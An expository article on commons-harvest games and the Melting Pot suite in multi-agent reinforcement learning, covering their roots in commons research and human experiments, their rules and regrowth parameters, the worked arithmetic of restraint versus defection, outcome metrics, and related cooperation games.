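# Commons-harvest environments and the Melting Pot evaluation suite in multi-agent reinforcement learning

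## Shared resources, social dilemmas and agents that learn

Commons harvest is a simulated game in which several artificial agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back only near other apples, so a group can keep harvesting until the game ends if it leaves enough of them unpicked, but picking too fast wipes them out permanently. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another, use the game to find out when self-interested learners preserve a shared resource. Melting Pot is a test suite that contains this game and dozens of others, and it measures how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The game grew out of research on fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, and is based most directly on a series of laboratory experiments in which people played nearly the same game.

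### Stock, flow and Hardin's herdsmen

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a forest or a groundwater basin, is hard to fence off, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Food is also used up by whoever eats it, and a weather forecast is also hard to keep from people who did not pay for it.

Economists divide a renewable resource into a stock, such as the fish now in a lake, and a flow, the new fish that the stock produces. Users can live off the flow, but its size depends on the stock they leave. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) used a fishery model in which *x* fish left after the harvest become *x*·e^(*r*(1 − *x*/*K*)) fish in the next period, where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the level at which an unfished stock settles. If *r* = 1 and *K* = 100, leaving 50 fish gives about 82, a flow of 32, while leaving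 10 gives about 25, a flow of 15. The flow is zero when users leave either 100 fish or none.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, illustrated the problem with a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 but does 3 in damage to the pasture. The owner bears a tenth of that damage, 0.3, and gains 0.7 overall. The other nine have the same incentive, but if all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," and he saw no way out unless an outside authority imposed rules.

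Hardin's pasture is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), who introduced the apple game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe the dilemma in game-theoretic terms. Taking more is typically the dominant choice, the one that gives a user a better result whatever the others do, because a user who holds back gains nothing and is still harmed by everyone else's harvest. Overuse by all is then a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing course alone, and even a user who foresees the overuse cannot prevent it alone.

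Real communities often manage better. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting the evidence. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes how her team screened more than 500 case studies to get comparable records for 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among the government-run ones. Ostrom looked for specific rules that went with success but eventually gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The long-lived systems were alike in more general ways. They had clear boundaries, users helped make the rules, monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses. Other scholars later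 reviewed more than 100 studies, and about two-thirds supported this pattern.

Ostrom's team kept the cases that were recorded in enough detail, so the sample cannot show how often commons fail in general, but it refutes the claim that users are always trapped. Self-government is not always the best arrangement, either. *Popular information*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2009) plain-language account of the prize, cites the oil pools of Texas and Oklahoma in the 1930s, where a failure to privatize caused massive waste. Ostrom also found that the pessimistic prediction holds up rather well among people who do not know one another and cannot communicate, conditions that experimenters can create at will.

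### People harvesting on a screen

In the early laboratory versions, eight people decided each round how many tokens to put into a shared pool whose returns fell with overuse. The group would have earned far more by putting in a total of 36 tokens than the 64 that theory predicted, but people put in even more than 64. These versions had no movement through space and no resource that grew.

Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, built an experiment closer to a video game. Five students at separate computers shared a grid of 20 by 50 cells, half of them filled with green tokens worth a cent each, and each steered a dot around the grid to collect them. The chance that an empty cell refilled was proportional to the share of its eight neighbors that still held tokens. A large bare patch could therefore recover only from its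 edges, and a grid with no tokens could not recover. A practice round included twenty seconds when nobody was supposed to collect tokens, so the students could watch them grow.

All 33 groups emptied the screen in the first round anyway, in 82 seconds on average, and then looked at a blank grid for another two and a half to three minutes. Each person collected about 180 tokens, while steady, spread-out picking would have yielded about 540. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since people who returned for another session played the first round much as they had before.

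For the second round, the experimenters imposed a property rule on nine groups and let another 20 vote on it, with each yes vote costing 50 tokens. The rule gave each person a fifth of the grid. Anyone who took a token from someone else's plot had a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined, and the fine rose with the second and third offense. Nine of the 20 voting groups adopted the rule. Harvests averaged 278 tokens per person in those groups and 289 in the groups that had the rule imposed, a difference well within chance. The groups that did not adopt it averaged 178. Even with the rule, groups harvested less than half of the 660 or so tokens per person that good management would have yielded in that longer round.

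Communication could achieve some of the same results without any enforcement. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) left the resource open to everyone but let groups talk face to face, and the groups agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had taken part in the property experiment copied the regime they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well, and they devised a wider variety of rules.

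*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010) then compared communication with punishment. The 165 participants played in groups of five, each group sharing a 29-by-29 grid that began with 210 tokens. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect little more than 210 tokens in a four-minute period, while one that kept the grid about half full and cleared it only at the end could expect up to 665. Each group played six periods. In three of them, people could neither communicate nor punish. In the other three, depending on the treatment, they could exchange text messages beforehand, spend one of their own tokens during play to take two from someone else, or do both. Half of the treatments put these three periods first.

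Groups that started without text messages or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Messages raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, on a base of roughly 300. Fines alone added about 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22, so they had no measurable effect. Groups that began with messages alone continued to harvest well once the chat closed, but the gains faded in groups that had both messages and fines and used the fines.

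Players who could not talk behaved no differently after a fine, while those who could talk slowed down. Janssen and the other experimenters suspected that fines are unclear without an explanation, because a player who loses two tokens cannot tell whether the fine was for speed, location or the total taken. Each treatment ran only five or six times, so the finer comparisons are based on few groups. The evidence is stronger that the resource collapses rapidly without talk or rules, since this happened in all three experiments.

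Researchers then replaced the human players with software. In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Commons Dilemma Experiments*, Janssen, Lee and Radtke (2009) simulated players that wandered at random and others that greedily collected tokens, but neither kind reproduced the patterns in the human data. Perolat and colleagues instead let their agents learn a strategy from scratch. They kept the regrowing grid but replaced the paid fine with zapping, which means firing a beam that removes another player from the game for a set number of steps. Zapping takes up the shooter's time but doesn't reduce its points. They also left out the chat, which had helped the human players most.

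### How an agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation (such as the colored squares within its view), takes an action such as moving forward or turning left, and gets a reward, a number the designers attached to some event such as picking an apple. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, a single run of the game from start to reset.

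Most agents learn to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1 and determines how much future rewards count. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent. Because leaving an apple unharvested brings a reward only later, an agent may strip a patch as a result of discounting as well as competition with other agents. A stripped patch is therefore not in itself proof of a social dilemma.

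The agents in these experiments learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates *Q*(*o*, *a*), the discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* on observation *o*. Training nudges each estimate toward *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent starts by acting at random, then increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, until only a tenth of its moves are random.

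When only one agent learns, an action's chances of success in a given situation stay the same, but they can change when other agents learn too. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained independent learners, agents that each learn from their own observations and rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. Suppose one agent finds early on that sparing a patch of apples earns it more reward, because its neighbors are still unskilled and rarely pass by. Once the neighbors have learned to find apples quickly, the patch is gone when the agent returns, and its estimate of the value of sparing the patch is wrong. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. Danassis and colleagues cite a result that suggests learning is especially hard in large groups, because the probability that a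 learning step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. Leibo and colleagues accepted this difficulty because they wanted to describe what simultaneous learners do, and people who share a real resource face the same difficulty.

### From a single choice to a whole policy

The formal name for such an environment is a Markov game: a multi-player environment in which the present state and everyone's actions determine the rewards and the chances of the next state. For *N* players it consists of:

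- a set of states *S*, which in the apple game means the positions of all players and all standing apples;
- a set of actions for each player, and an observation function that gives the part of the state each player can see;
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), which gives the probability of every possible next state;
- a reward function *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for each player *i*.

Player *i*'s long-term payoff from a starting state *s*₀ is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards, *V*ᵢ(*s*₀) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ᵢ]. This payoff depends on every player's policy. Commons harvest is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

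If the game has only one state, two players and two actions, "cooperate" and "defect", it reduces to the kind of payoff table used for the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *S* for cooperating with a defector, and *T* for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*) or both. Leibo and colleagues give a classic example of each case.

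| Game | *R* | *P* | *S* | *T* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |

Picking an apple is harmless in a full patch but ruinous in a nearly bare one, so it takes many moves to tell whether a player is cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation as a property of a whole policy. They chose a measurable behavior, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold counted as cooperative, those above the higher one counted as defecting, and those in between were left unclassified. The researchers then had sampled policies play each other in all four pairings and averaged the payoffs to estimate *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*. If the inequalities hold from some starting state, the Markov game is a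 sequential social dilemma.

Modelling a social dilemma with agents that learn leads to different conclusions from a payoff table, because the agents must also learn how to carry out a policy, and cooperating may be harder or easier to learn than defecting. Leibo and colleagues built two games that both produced prisoner's-dilemma payoff tables, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in one game and less in the other.

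The definition leaves the analyst to choose the behavior, the thresholds and the policies to sample. Beam use was a sensible measure of defection in the apple-collecting game Gathering, where apples always regrew after a fixed delay and aggression was the only way to defect. In commons harvest, a player can destroy the orchard by overharvesting, without using the beam. A two-by-two table also can't represent the twelve players in Perolat and colleagues' version of commons harvest, so they plotted the average return from each of two policies against the number of players using one of them.

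## The rules of commons harvest and how outcomes are measured

Researchers have rebuilt commons harvest several times since Perolat and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The rules have stayed much the same, but the numerical parameters that determine how hard the orchard is to preserve have changed. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in the Melting Pot suite.

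### One step of play

At the start of each step, every player receives a picture of the squares around it. In the 2017 game the picture covered 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Melting Pot players see a smaller window of 11 by 11 squares, which covers nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. Melting Pot draws each square with 8 by 8 pixels, so the neural network receives an 88-by-88 color image and must also learn what an apple looks like. A player can't see how many apples are left on the rest of the map. In the 2017 game each player saw itself in blue and everyone else in red, so it couldn't recognize a particular player who had stripped a patch earlier.

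All players then simultaneously choose one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; fire the beam; or stand still. A player automatically eats an apple by moving onto its square, which earns a reward of 1, so the only way to spare an apple is to stay off its square.

Firing sends a beam in the direction the player faces. In the 2017 game, the beam was 5 squares wide and removed any player in its path from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues give its length as 20 squares in their general description and 10 in their main training run. The researchers preferred removal to the fines used in the laboratory experiments because it works inside the game and not only on the score.

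The beam in Melting Pot seems much weaker, based on meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, the documentation of a third-party port that aims to match the original. In the port, the beam reaches 3 squares ahead and 1 square to either side, walls block it, and a player must wait 2 steps between shots. A player who is hit returns after only 4 steps at one of the normal starting points, so a hit matters mostly because of where the player comes back.

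Finally, some of the empty apple sites regrow, and the next step begins. The 2017 game ended and reset after 1,000 steps, while games in the port end at a random time. If players knew which step was last, they would have a reason to clear the orchard just before it, as a well-managed group in the laboratory experiments would have done. Players can't time this exactly when the end is random.

### How apples grow back

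Apples can regrow only at sites that held one at the start. The chance that an apple regrows at an empty site in a given step depends on how many apples are within distance 2 of that site. On a square grid, 12 squares are that close: the four adjacent ones, the four diagonal ones, and the four two squares away in a straight line.

| Apples within distance 2 | Chance per step, 2017 | Mean wait in steps | Chance per step, Melting Pot | Mean wait in steps |
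|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 | 0.025 | 40 |

The mean wait is one divided by the chance of regrowth, assuming the number of neighbors stays the same. In both versions, a patch that has lost its last apple and lies more than two squares from any other apple does not regrow until the next game.

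Apples regrow more slowly with the Melting Pot numbers, especially in a patch that is nearly bare. Suppose only the center apple survives in a patch of 13 sites, so that each of the 12 empty sites has one neighboring apple. The first new apple appears after about 9 steps on average with the 2017 numbers, but after about 84 with those of Melting Pot. In that time another player could easily take the last apple.

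The chance of regrowth also rises in jumps, whereas in the first laboratory version it rose in proportion to the number of neighbors. In Melting Pot, a site with twelve neighbors regrows no faster than a site with three. A group can therefore thin out a full patch without slowing its regrowth, as long as sites keep at least three neighbors. The chance drops to a fifth with two neighbors, to a fifth of that with one, and to zero with none.

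Agapiou and colleagues give one set of regrowth probabilities for all their maps, but on the Open map meltingpot-pz uses 0.0025 instead of 0.001 for a site with one neighbor, which shortens the mean wait from 1,000 steps to 400. Its Closed and Partnership maps use the published values. Anyone comparing results on the Open map needs to check which value the code used.

### The Open, Closed and Partnership maps

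Melting Pot has three maps for the game, each with seven players. In the port, each map measures 24 by 18 squares, so a player's view covers at most about 28 percent of it.

The Open map has walls only around its outer edge, so any player can walk to any patch. A patch survives only if every player leaves some of it unharvested.

The Closed map puts the apples in two rooms, each with several patches and a single entrance. One player can guard the entrance with the beam and harvest the room alone. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as turning one difficult problem for a group into separate, easier problems for individuals. A player that keeps others out only has to learn not to deplete its own supply of apples.

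On the Partnership map, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two players. Each must trust the other to guard one entrance and to leave enough apples unpicked. Two players start each game inside the apple-growing area. A player who is zapped always reappears outside it and can return only through a corridor where a player inside can easily zap them again.

Perolat and colleagues first varied the walls, building three maps with the same apples in the same places. One had four walled regions with a single entrance each, another added two more entrances to each region, and the last had no walls inside. Any difference in behavior among these maps therefore comes from how easily players can shut others out. A fourth map had single entrances but packed the apples in one region more tightly, so they regrew faster there.

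*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage selfish agents do on its own versions of the three maps by mixing agents trained on the whole group's reward with agents trained only on their own. On the Open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced what the others earned, usually by taking the last apple of a patch. On the Closed map, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much damage. A lone selfish agent that has emptied one room must first find the entrance to the other, so the walls protect the second room even when no agent is guarding it.

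### The arithmetic of a single patch

A patch of 13 sites is small enough to work through by hand. The numbers below are an illustration, not a published result, and they ignore walking time.

Suppose the players always spare the center apple and its four adjacent neighbors, and eat anything that grows on the other eight sites as soon as it appears. Each of the four diagonal sites has three spared apples within distance 2, so with Melting Pot's numbers it regrows with a chance of 0.025 per step. Each of the four outermost sites has only two, so its chance is 0.005. The patch then yields

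4 × 0.025 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.12 apples per step,

or about 120 apples in 1,000 steps. Eating the five spared apples yields 5, and the patch never produces anything again.

A group that wants the most apples should keep the patch, but an agent that discounts the future may do better by stripping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady flow of 0.12 apples per step is worth 0.12/(1 − 0.99) = 12 apples now. A lone owner should therefore keep the patch, since stripping it yields only five apples. If seven players share the flow equally, each share is worth only about 1.7 apples, so a player who can take all five does better by taking them.

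Two players sharing the patch would get 6 each, slightly more than 5, while three would get 4 each. This fits the design of the maps, where a guard who holds a room alone has a strong reason to preserve it and two partners have a weak one. Seven players in the open have no reason to hold back unless they give future rewards enough weight, which would take a discount factor of about 0.9966 or higher.

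Even a patient player may do better to strip a patch if rivals will soon arrive and strip it themselves. Without discounting, a player alone at the patch needs 5/0.12, or about 42 steps, to collect as many apples from regrowth as it could have taken at once. If rivals will arrive sooner than that, it should take the apples first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even point is about 54 steps. Agapiou and colleagues describe the same incentive. They note that a player alone has no reason to eat the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the game, but a player with company may want to eat it before somebody else does.

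Without discounting, the reason to defect is fear that others will defect, not greed. Each of seven patient sharers would collect about 17 apples over 1,000 steps, compared with 5 from grabbing, as long as the other six held back. Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they measured actual returns on all three maps: an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, and better by defecting if some others defect. However, they compared undiscounted scores, while the agents learn from discounted ones. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 may therefore have an incentive to defect even when everyone else cooperates, which the undiscounted scores would not show.

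The players must also learn which apples to spare. If they leave the center and its four diagonal neighbors instead of the four adjacent ones, each of the other eight sites has exactly three spared apples nearby. The flow rises to 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 apples per step, two-thirds more from the same number of spared apples. The discounted total of a one-seventh share is still only about 2.9, so players are still tempted to grab.

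### How later versions differ

The best strategy for the same patch can differ between versions of the game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a version called Harvest, with five players and a view of 15 by 15 squares. A site regrew with a chance of 0.005 with one apple nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. Leaving the patch's center and its adjacent neighbors unharvested then yields 0.28 apples per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 28 apples, or 5.6 to each of five players, and restraint narrowly beats grabbing. With the 2017 numbers, the yield is 0.24 apples per step, worth only 2 apples to each of that game's twelve players. A learning method may therefore preserve the orchard in one version because that version is easier, rather than because the method is better.

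Harvest also has a different layout, in which apples between the patches connect them to varying degrees. Hughes and colleagues point out that a sustainable player should pick from dense areas and avoid the apples that link patches. On a map with isolated patches, a player can judge each patch separately.

In Harvest, a beam hit also works differently: instead of removing the target, it takes 50 points from them and 1 from the shooter. The target loses the value of 50 apples, which can be a large part of a player's earnings, but stays on the map and can keep picking. In the 2017 game, a removed player can't pick for a while, so zapping can protect the orchard simply by reducing the number of pickers. In Harvest, it can do so only by changing how players behave.

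*SocialJax* addresses the computing demands of training. Guo and colleagues note that training in Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors, so they rewrote commons harvest and several other games in JAX, a programming library that lets thousands of copies run at once on a graphics processor. A single copy of commons harvest runs more slowly than the original, at about 1,200 steps per second compared with 3,700, but 4,096 copies together reach about 790,000. They report that training as a whole is at least 50 times faster than with one of the standard toolkits for Melting Pot.

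Guo and colleagues kept Melting Pot's published regrowth numbers and its 11-by-11 view but drew new maps. They also replaced the pixel images with a grid of numbers, one for each kind of object. This probably makes the game easier to learn, because the agent no longer has to identify objects from pixels. All the academic entrants in a 2023 contest built on Melting Pot made a similar simplification, shrinking each square to a single pixel before training.

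Some recent versions remove the limit on what players can see. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used an 8-by-8 grid with one tree that holds 16 apples and two players who can see the whole grid. The paper also includes a 16-by-16 grid with four players and three trees, where a tree disappears permanently once players have taken all its apples. On that grid the total can never regrow beyond 16 apples, about one tree's worth, so players cannot restore all of the starting stock.

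In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) kept a larger game, with seven players on a map of 16 by 38 squares, and added the fines of 1 and 50 points from Harvest. Every player saw the whole map in their main experiments, though they also ran tests with a 15-by-15 window. With a full view, a player can see that a distant patch is running out or that a rival is approaching, whereas a player in Melting Pot often finds out only on arrival.

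| Version | View | Chance of regrowth with 1, 2, and 3 or more apples nearby | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 20 by 21 squares | 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 (0.1 from five apples) | 12 players; beam removes a player for 25 steps |
| Hughes and colleagues | 15 by 15 squares | 0.005, 0.02, 0.05 | 5 players; linked patches; beam costs the shooter 1 and the target 50 |
| Agapiou and colleagues | 11 by 11 squares, as pixels | 0.001, 0.005, 0.025 | 7 players; Open, Closed and Partnership maps; beam removes a player |
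| Guo and colleagues | 11 by 11 squares, as object codes | 0.001, 0.005, 0.025 | new layouts of the three maps; thousands of copies run in parallel |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | whole map | rises with the apples left standing | 2 players and one tree, or 4 players and three trees |
| Mohamed and colleagues | whole map in the main experiments | rises with the apples nearby | 7 players; beam costs the shooter 1 and the target 50 |

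Papers often call all of these versions commons harvest or Harvest. Two learning methods can be compared fairly only if both ran on the same version, and a result from a small, fully visible grid should be tested on Melting Pot's maps before anyone assumes it holds there.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

One agent's total return shows little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, which later papers have adopted in part. In the formulas, *N* is the number of players, *T* is the number of steps in an episode, *R*ᵢ is the return of player *i*, and E[…] is the average over many episodes.

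**Efficiency** is the total reward of the group per step:

*U* = E[(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *T*]

If two players earn 30 and 10 in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 40/1,000 = 0.04. Some papers don't divide by the number of steps, *T*, and instead report the total, often called collective return. Neither measure shows who got the apples or whether any were left at the end.

When the beam imposes fines, efficiency no longer measures the harvest. Each hit in Harvest lowers the group's total by 51 points, so a group that picked 1,000 apples and landed 20 hits would finish at −20. Hughes and colleagues plotted the number of apples eaten separately because some of their groups managed the orchard well but lost huge amounts to fines. In one experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, the average collective return was −1,935. A return that low indicates heavy fining but not what happened to the apples.

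**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of players and compares them with the total:

*E* = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|) / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ)

For returns of 30 and 10, the double sum counts the difference of 20 twice, which gives 40. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and 1/*N* if one player takes everything. The minimum is therefore 0.5 with two players but about 0.14 with seven, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

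Equality also doesn't depend on the players' total return. Seven players who each eat one apple and then get no more have an equality of 1, the maximum. The formula breaks down when fines push returns below zero. For example, returns of 30 and −20 give an equality of −1.5, which has no meaning. And because equality is calculated from the returns of a single episode, it is low for players who take turns across episodes. If two players earn 40 and 0 in one episode and 0 and 40 in the next, equality is 0.5 both times, although their totals are the same.

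**Sustainability** is the average time at which players collect their rewards:

*S* = E[(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *N*]

Here *t*ᵢ is the average step number at which player *i* received a positive reward. Players who harvest at an even rate over 1,000 steps score about 500, while players who harvest everything at an even rate in the first 100 steps score about 50.

A group can score high with a small harvest. A group that eats ten apples at regular intervals also scores about 500, and a group that eats nothing until step 900 scores more than 900. The measure also weights every player equally. If one player eats 100 apples at an average time of 500 and another eats a single apple at step 10, the group scores 255, even though nearly all the eating was spread over the whole episode. *t*ᵢ is undefined for a player who eats nothing, so the analyst has to decide how to treat that player.

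**Peace** is the average number of players who are in the game and not waiting out a zap:

*P* = E[*NT* − (total player-steps spent in time-out)] / *T*

With seven players and no hits, peace is 7. If players are hit forty times in 1,000 steps and each hit removes a player for 25 steps, 1,000 player-steps are lost and peace falls to (7,000 − 1,000)/1,000 = 6. If each hit removed a player for only 4 steps, as in the Melting Pot port, the same number of hits would reduce peace only to 6.84. Peace therefore depends on the length of the time-out as well as on how often players are hit.

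Peace measures only the effect of shots that hit. It does not fall when players miss, or when a guard keeps everyone else out of a room just by being there. The measure is also the same whether a player is defending a patch against overharvesting or attacking a careful neighbor. In a version with fines, nobody leaves the game, so peace stays at its maximum however much the players shoot. Hughes and colleagues dropped the measure and used *P* for the amount of waste that players clean up in another game.

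### Measures added since

Guo and colleagues count the apples remaining on the map, which none of the four original measures does. On their Open map, agents trained only on their own rewards left about 1 apple, while agents trained on the group's total reward left about 24. Leaving more apples is not always better, though. Agents with the strongest built-in preference for others' rewards left about 38, but their return was about 255, compared with 420 for the agents trained on the group's total. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and in extreme cases nobody picks any.

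Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues record how often an agent eats the last apple on the map, after which no more can grow. On the 16-by-16 grid, agents trained with the ordinary reward of 1 per apple did this in 25 of 50 test episodes, and agents acting at random did it in all 50. In these tests, the experimenters removed some of the apples partway through. The measure is easy to interpret and hard to inflate by harvesting late or unequally. However, it detects only complete collapse, so a group that destroys all but one of its patches gets the same result as a group that keeps them all.

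Mohamed and colleagues add two measures of how the worst-off players fare. One is simply the lowest return of any agent. The other is Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls when returns are unequal. For commons harvest they compute it by adding 1 to each player's return (counting negative returns as zero), multiplying the results together, taking the *N*th root and subtracting 1. They average each agent's return over many episodes first, so players who take turns do not look unequal. For two players who share 40 apples over 1,000 steps, the measures compare as follows:

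| Returns | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.04 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 40 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.4 |

In the paper's commons harvest results, the agents with the highest collective return produced many more apples than ordinary self-interested learners, but nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent, and the group's Nash welfare was lower than that of the ordinary learners. Nash welfare also needs careful interpretation, because the agents that scored highest on it in this game took no account of the others.

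Melting Pot's main score is an average return, so, like efficiency, it doesn't measure how evenly rewards are shared. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, chose it because it is clear and makes algorithms easy to compare. They suggest that, before putting agents to practical use, people also measure what happens to the unfamiliar players who share the map with the agents under test, and how evenly any gain or harm is spread among those players. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that players on the Closed map could in principle take turns in the rooms and collect as many apples as a guard who shuts everyone else out, but that the score would not reward them for the much fairer result.

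## Related tasks: cleaning, planting, claiming land and using up a finite stock

An agent cooperates in commons harvest by leaving apples alone, but some other games require it to act. Hughes and colleagues use the standard distinction between commons dilemmas and public goods dilemmas. In a commons dilemma, or problem of appropriation, people gain by taking from a shared resource and so deplete it. In a public goods dilemma, or problem of provision, somebody has to make a personal sacrifice to supply a resource that everyone shares. A player that stands still throughout a game does no harm in commons harvest, but it is a free rider in a game where the group depends on shared work.

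Five other games in the Melting Pot suite cover both kinds of problem, and some add fights over territory or differences in taste.

### Clean Up: someone has to do the work

Clean Up comes from the same 2018 paper as Harvest. Apples worth a reward of 1 each grow in a field, but only while a distant river is clean enough. At each step, new waste appears in the river with a probability of 0.5, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing at the 40 percent limit, although the formula in the paper's appendix reverses this relationship. Each game starts with waste just past the limit, so no player can eat until someone cleans the river.

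Players clean with a short-range beam, so a cleaner has to leave the field and earns no reward while cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues note that in their seven-player version, apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once. The group therefore does best with about two players in the river and the rest in the field. Taking turns at cleaning would spread the apples more evenly.

In Clean Up, players are tempted to stay in the field while others clean. Guo and colleagues measured returns in *SocialJax* and found that the motive to defect was greed, because a player does better by defecting once enough others cooperate. In commons harvest, the motive was fear that others would defect. Confidence in one's partners therefore removes a reason to grab apples in commons harvest, but gives a player a reason to stop cleaning in Clean Up.

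In the *SocialJax* version, apples grow only if at least three players clean. A player who sees two others cleaning may therefore have a selfish reason to join them, but much less reason if three others are already cleaning.

Neglecting the river in Clean Up does no lasting damage, since players can clean it at any time and the apples come back. Leibo and colleagues therefore class Clean Up as reversible and commons harvest as irreversible. However, Clean Up can be harder to start learning, because an agent must clean for a while before any apples appear, and they appear away from where it cleaned. In commons harvest, even a careless agent earns rewards at once by eating the apples already there. Agents that Guo and colleagues trained only on their own individual rewards finished with a group return of 67 on the Open map of commons harvest and 0 in Clean Up.

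### Allelopathic Harvest: agreeing on a color

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied a game based on allelopathy, the suppression of one plant by another. Berries of different colors suppress each other, so a field ripens fastest when all its plants are the same color.

The Melting Pot version has 16 players and 348 plants, initially 116 each of red, green and blue. Players eat ripe berries and can use a planting beam to change the color of unripe ones. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the number of plants of its color. A game lasts 2,000 steps, and a berry takes an average of about 1,700 steps to ripen in the starting mix, or about 575 if all the plants are the same color.

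Players also differ in taste, with eight getting 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight getting 2 for green and 1 for any other. The table shows what this means for each player over a full game. The figures are illustrative and assume that players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, lose no time walking or planting, and leave each other's favorites alone when there is more than one color.

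| Field | Berries per step | Return of a player who prefers red | Return of a player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each color | 0.20 | 42 | 42 |
| Half red, half green | 0.30 | 76 | 76 |
| All red | 0.61 | 151 | 76 |

An all-red field is better than the starting mix even for players who prefer green, and no worse for them than an even split between red and green. The group therefore does best by planting a single color. But an all-green field would be just as good for the group, and each side would like the other to switch.

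Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating. Converting the whole field takes 232 changes of color, fewer than 15 per player if everyone helps. The first change raises the group's harvest by only 0.00001 berries per step, because one color gains hardly more than another loses. Later changes add more, about 0.0028 berries per step once 300 plants are red and the other colors have 24 each. But the planter can expect only a sixteenth of that gain, which is worth about 0.02 berries now at a discount factor of 0.99.

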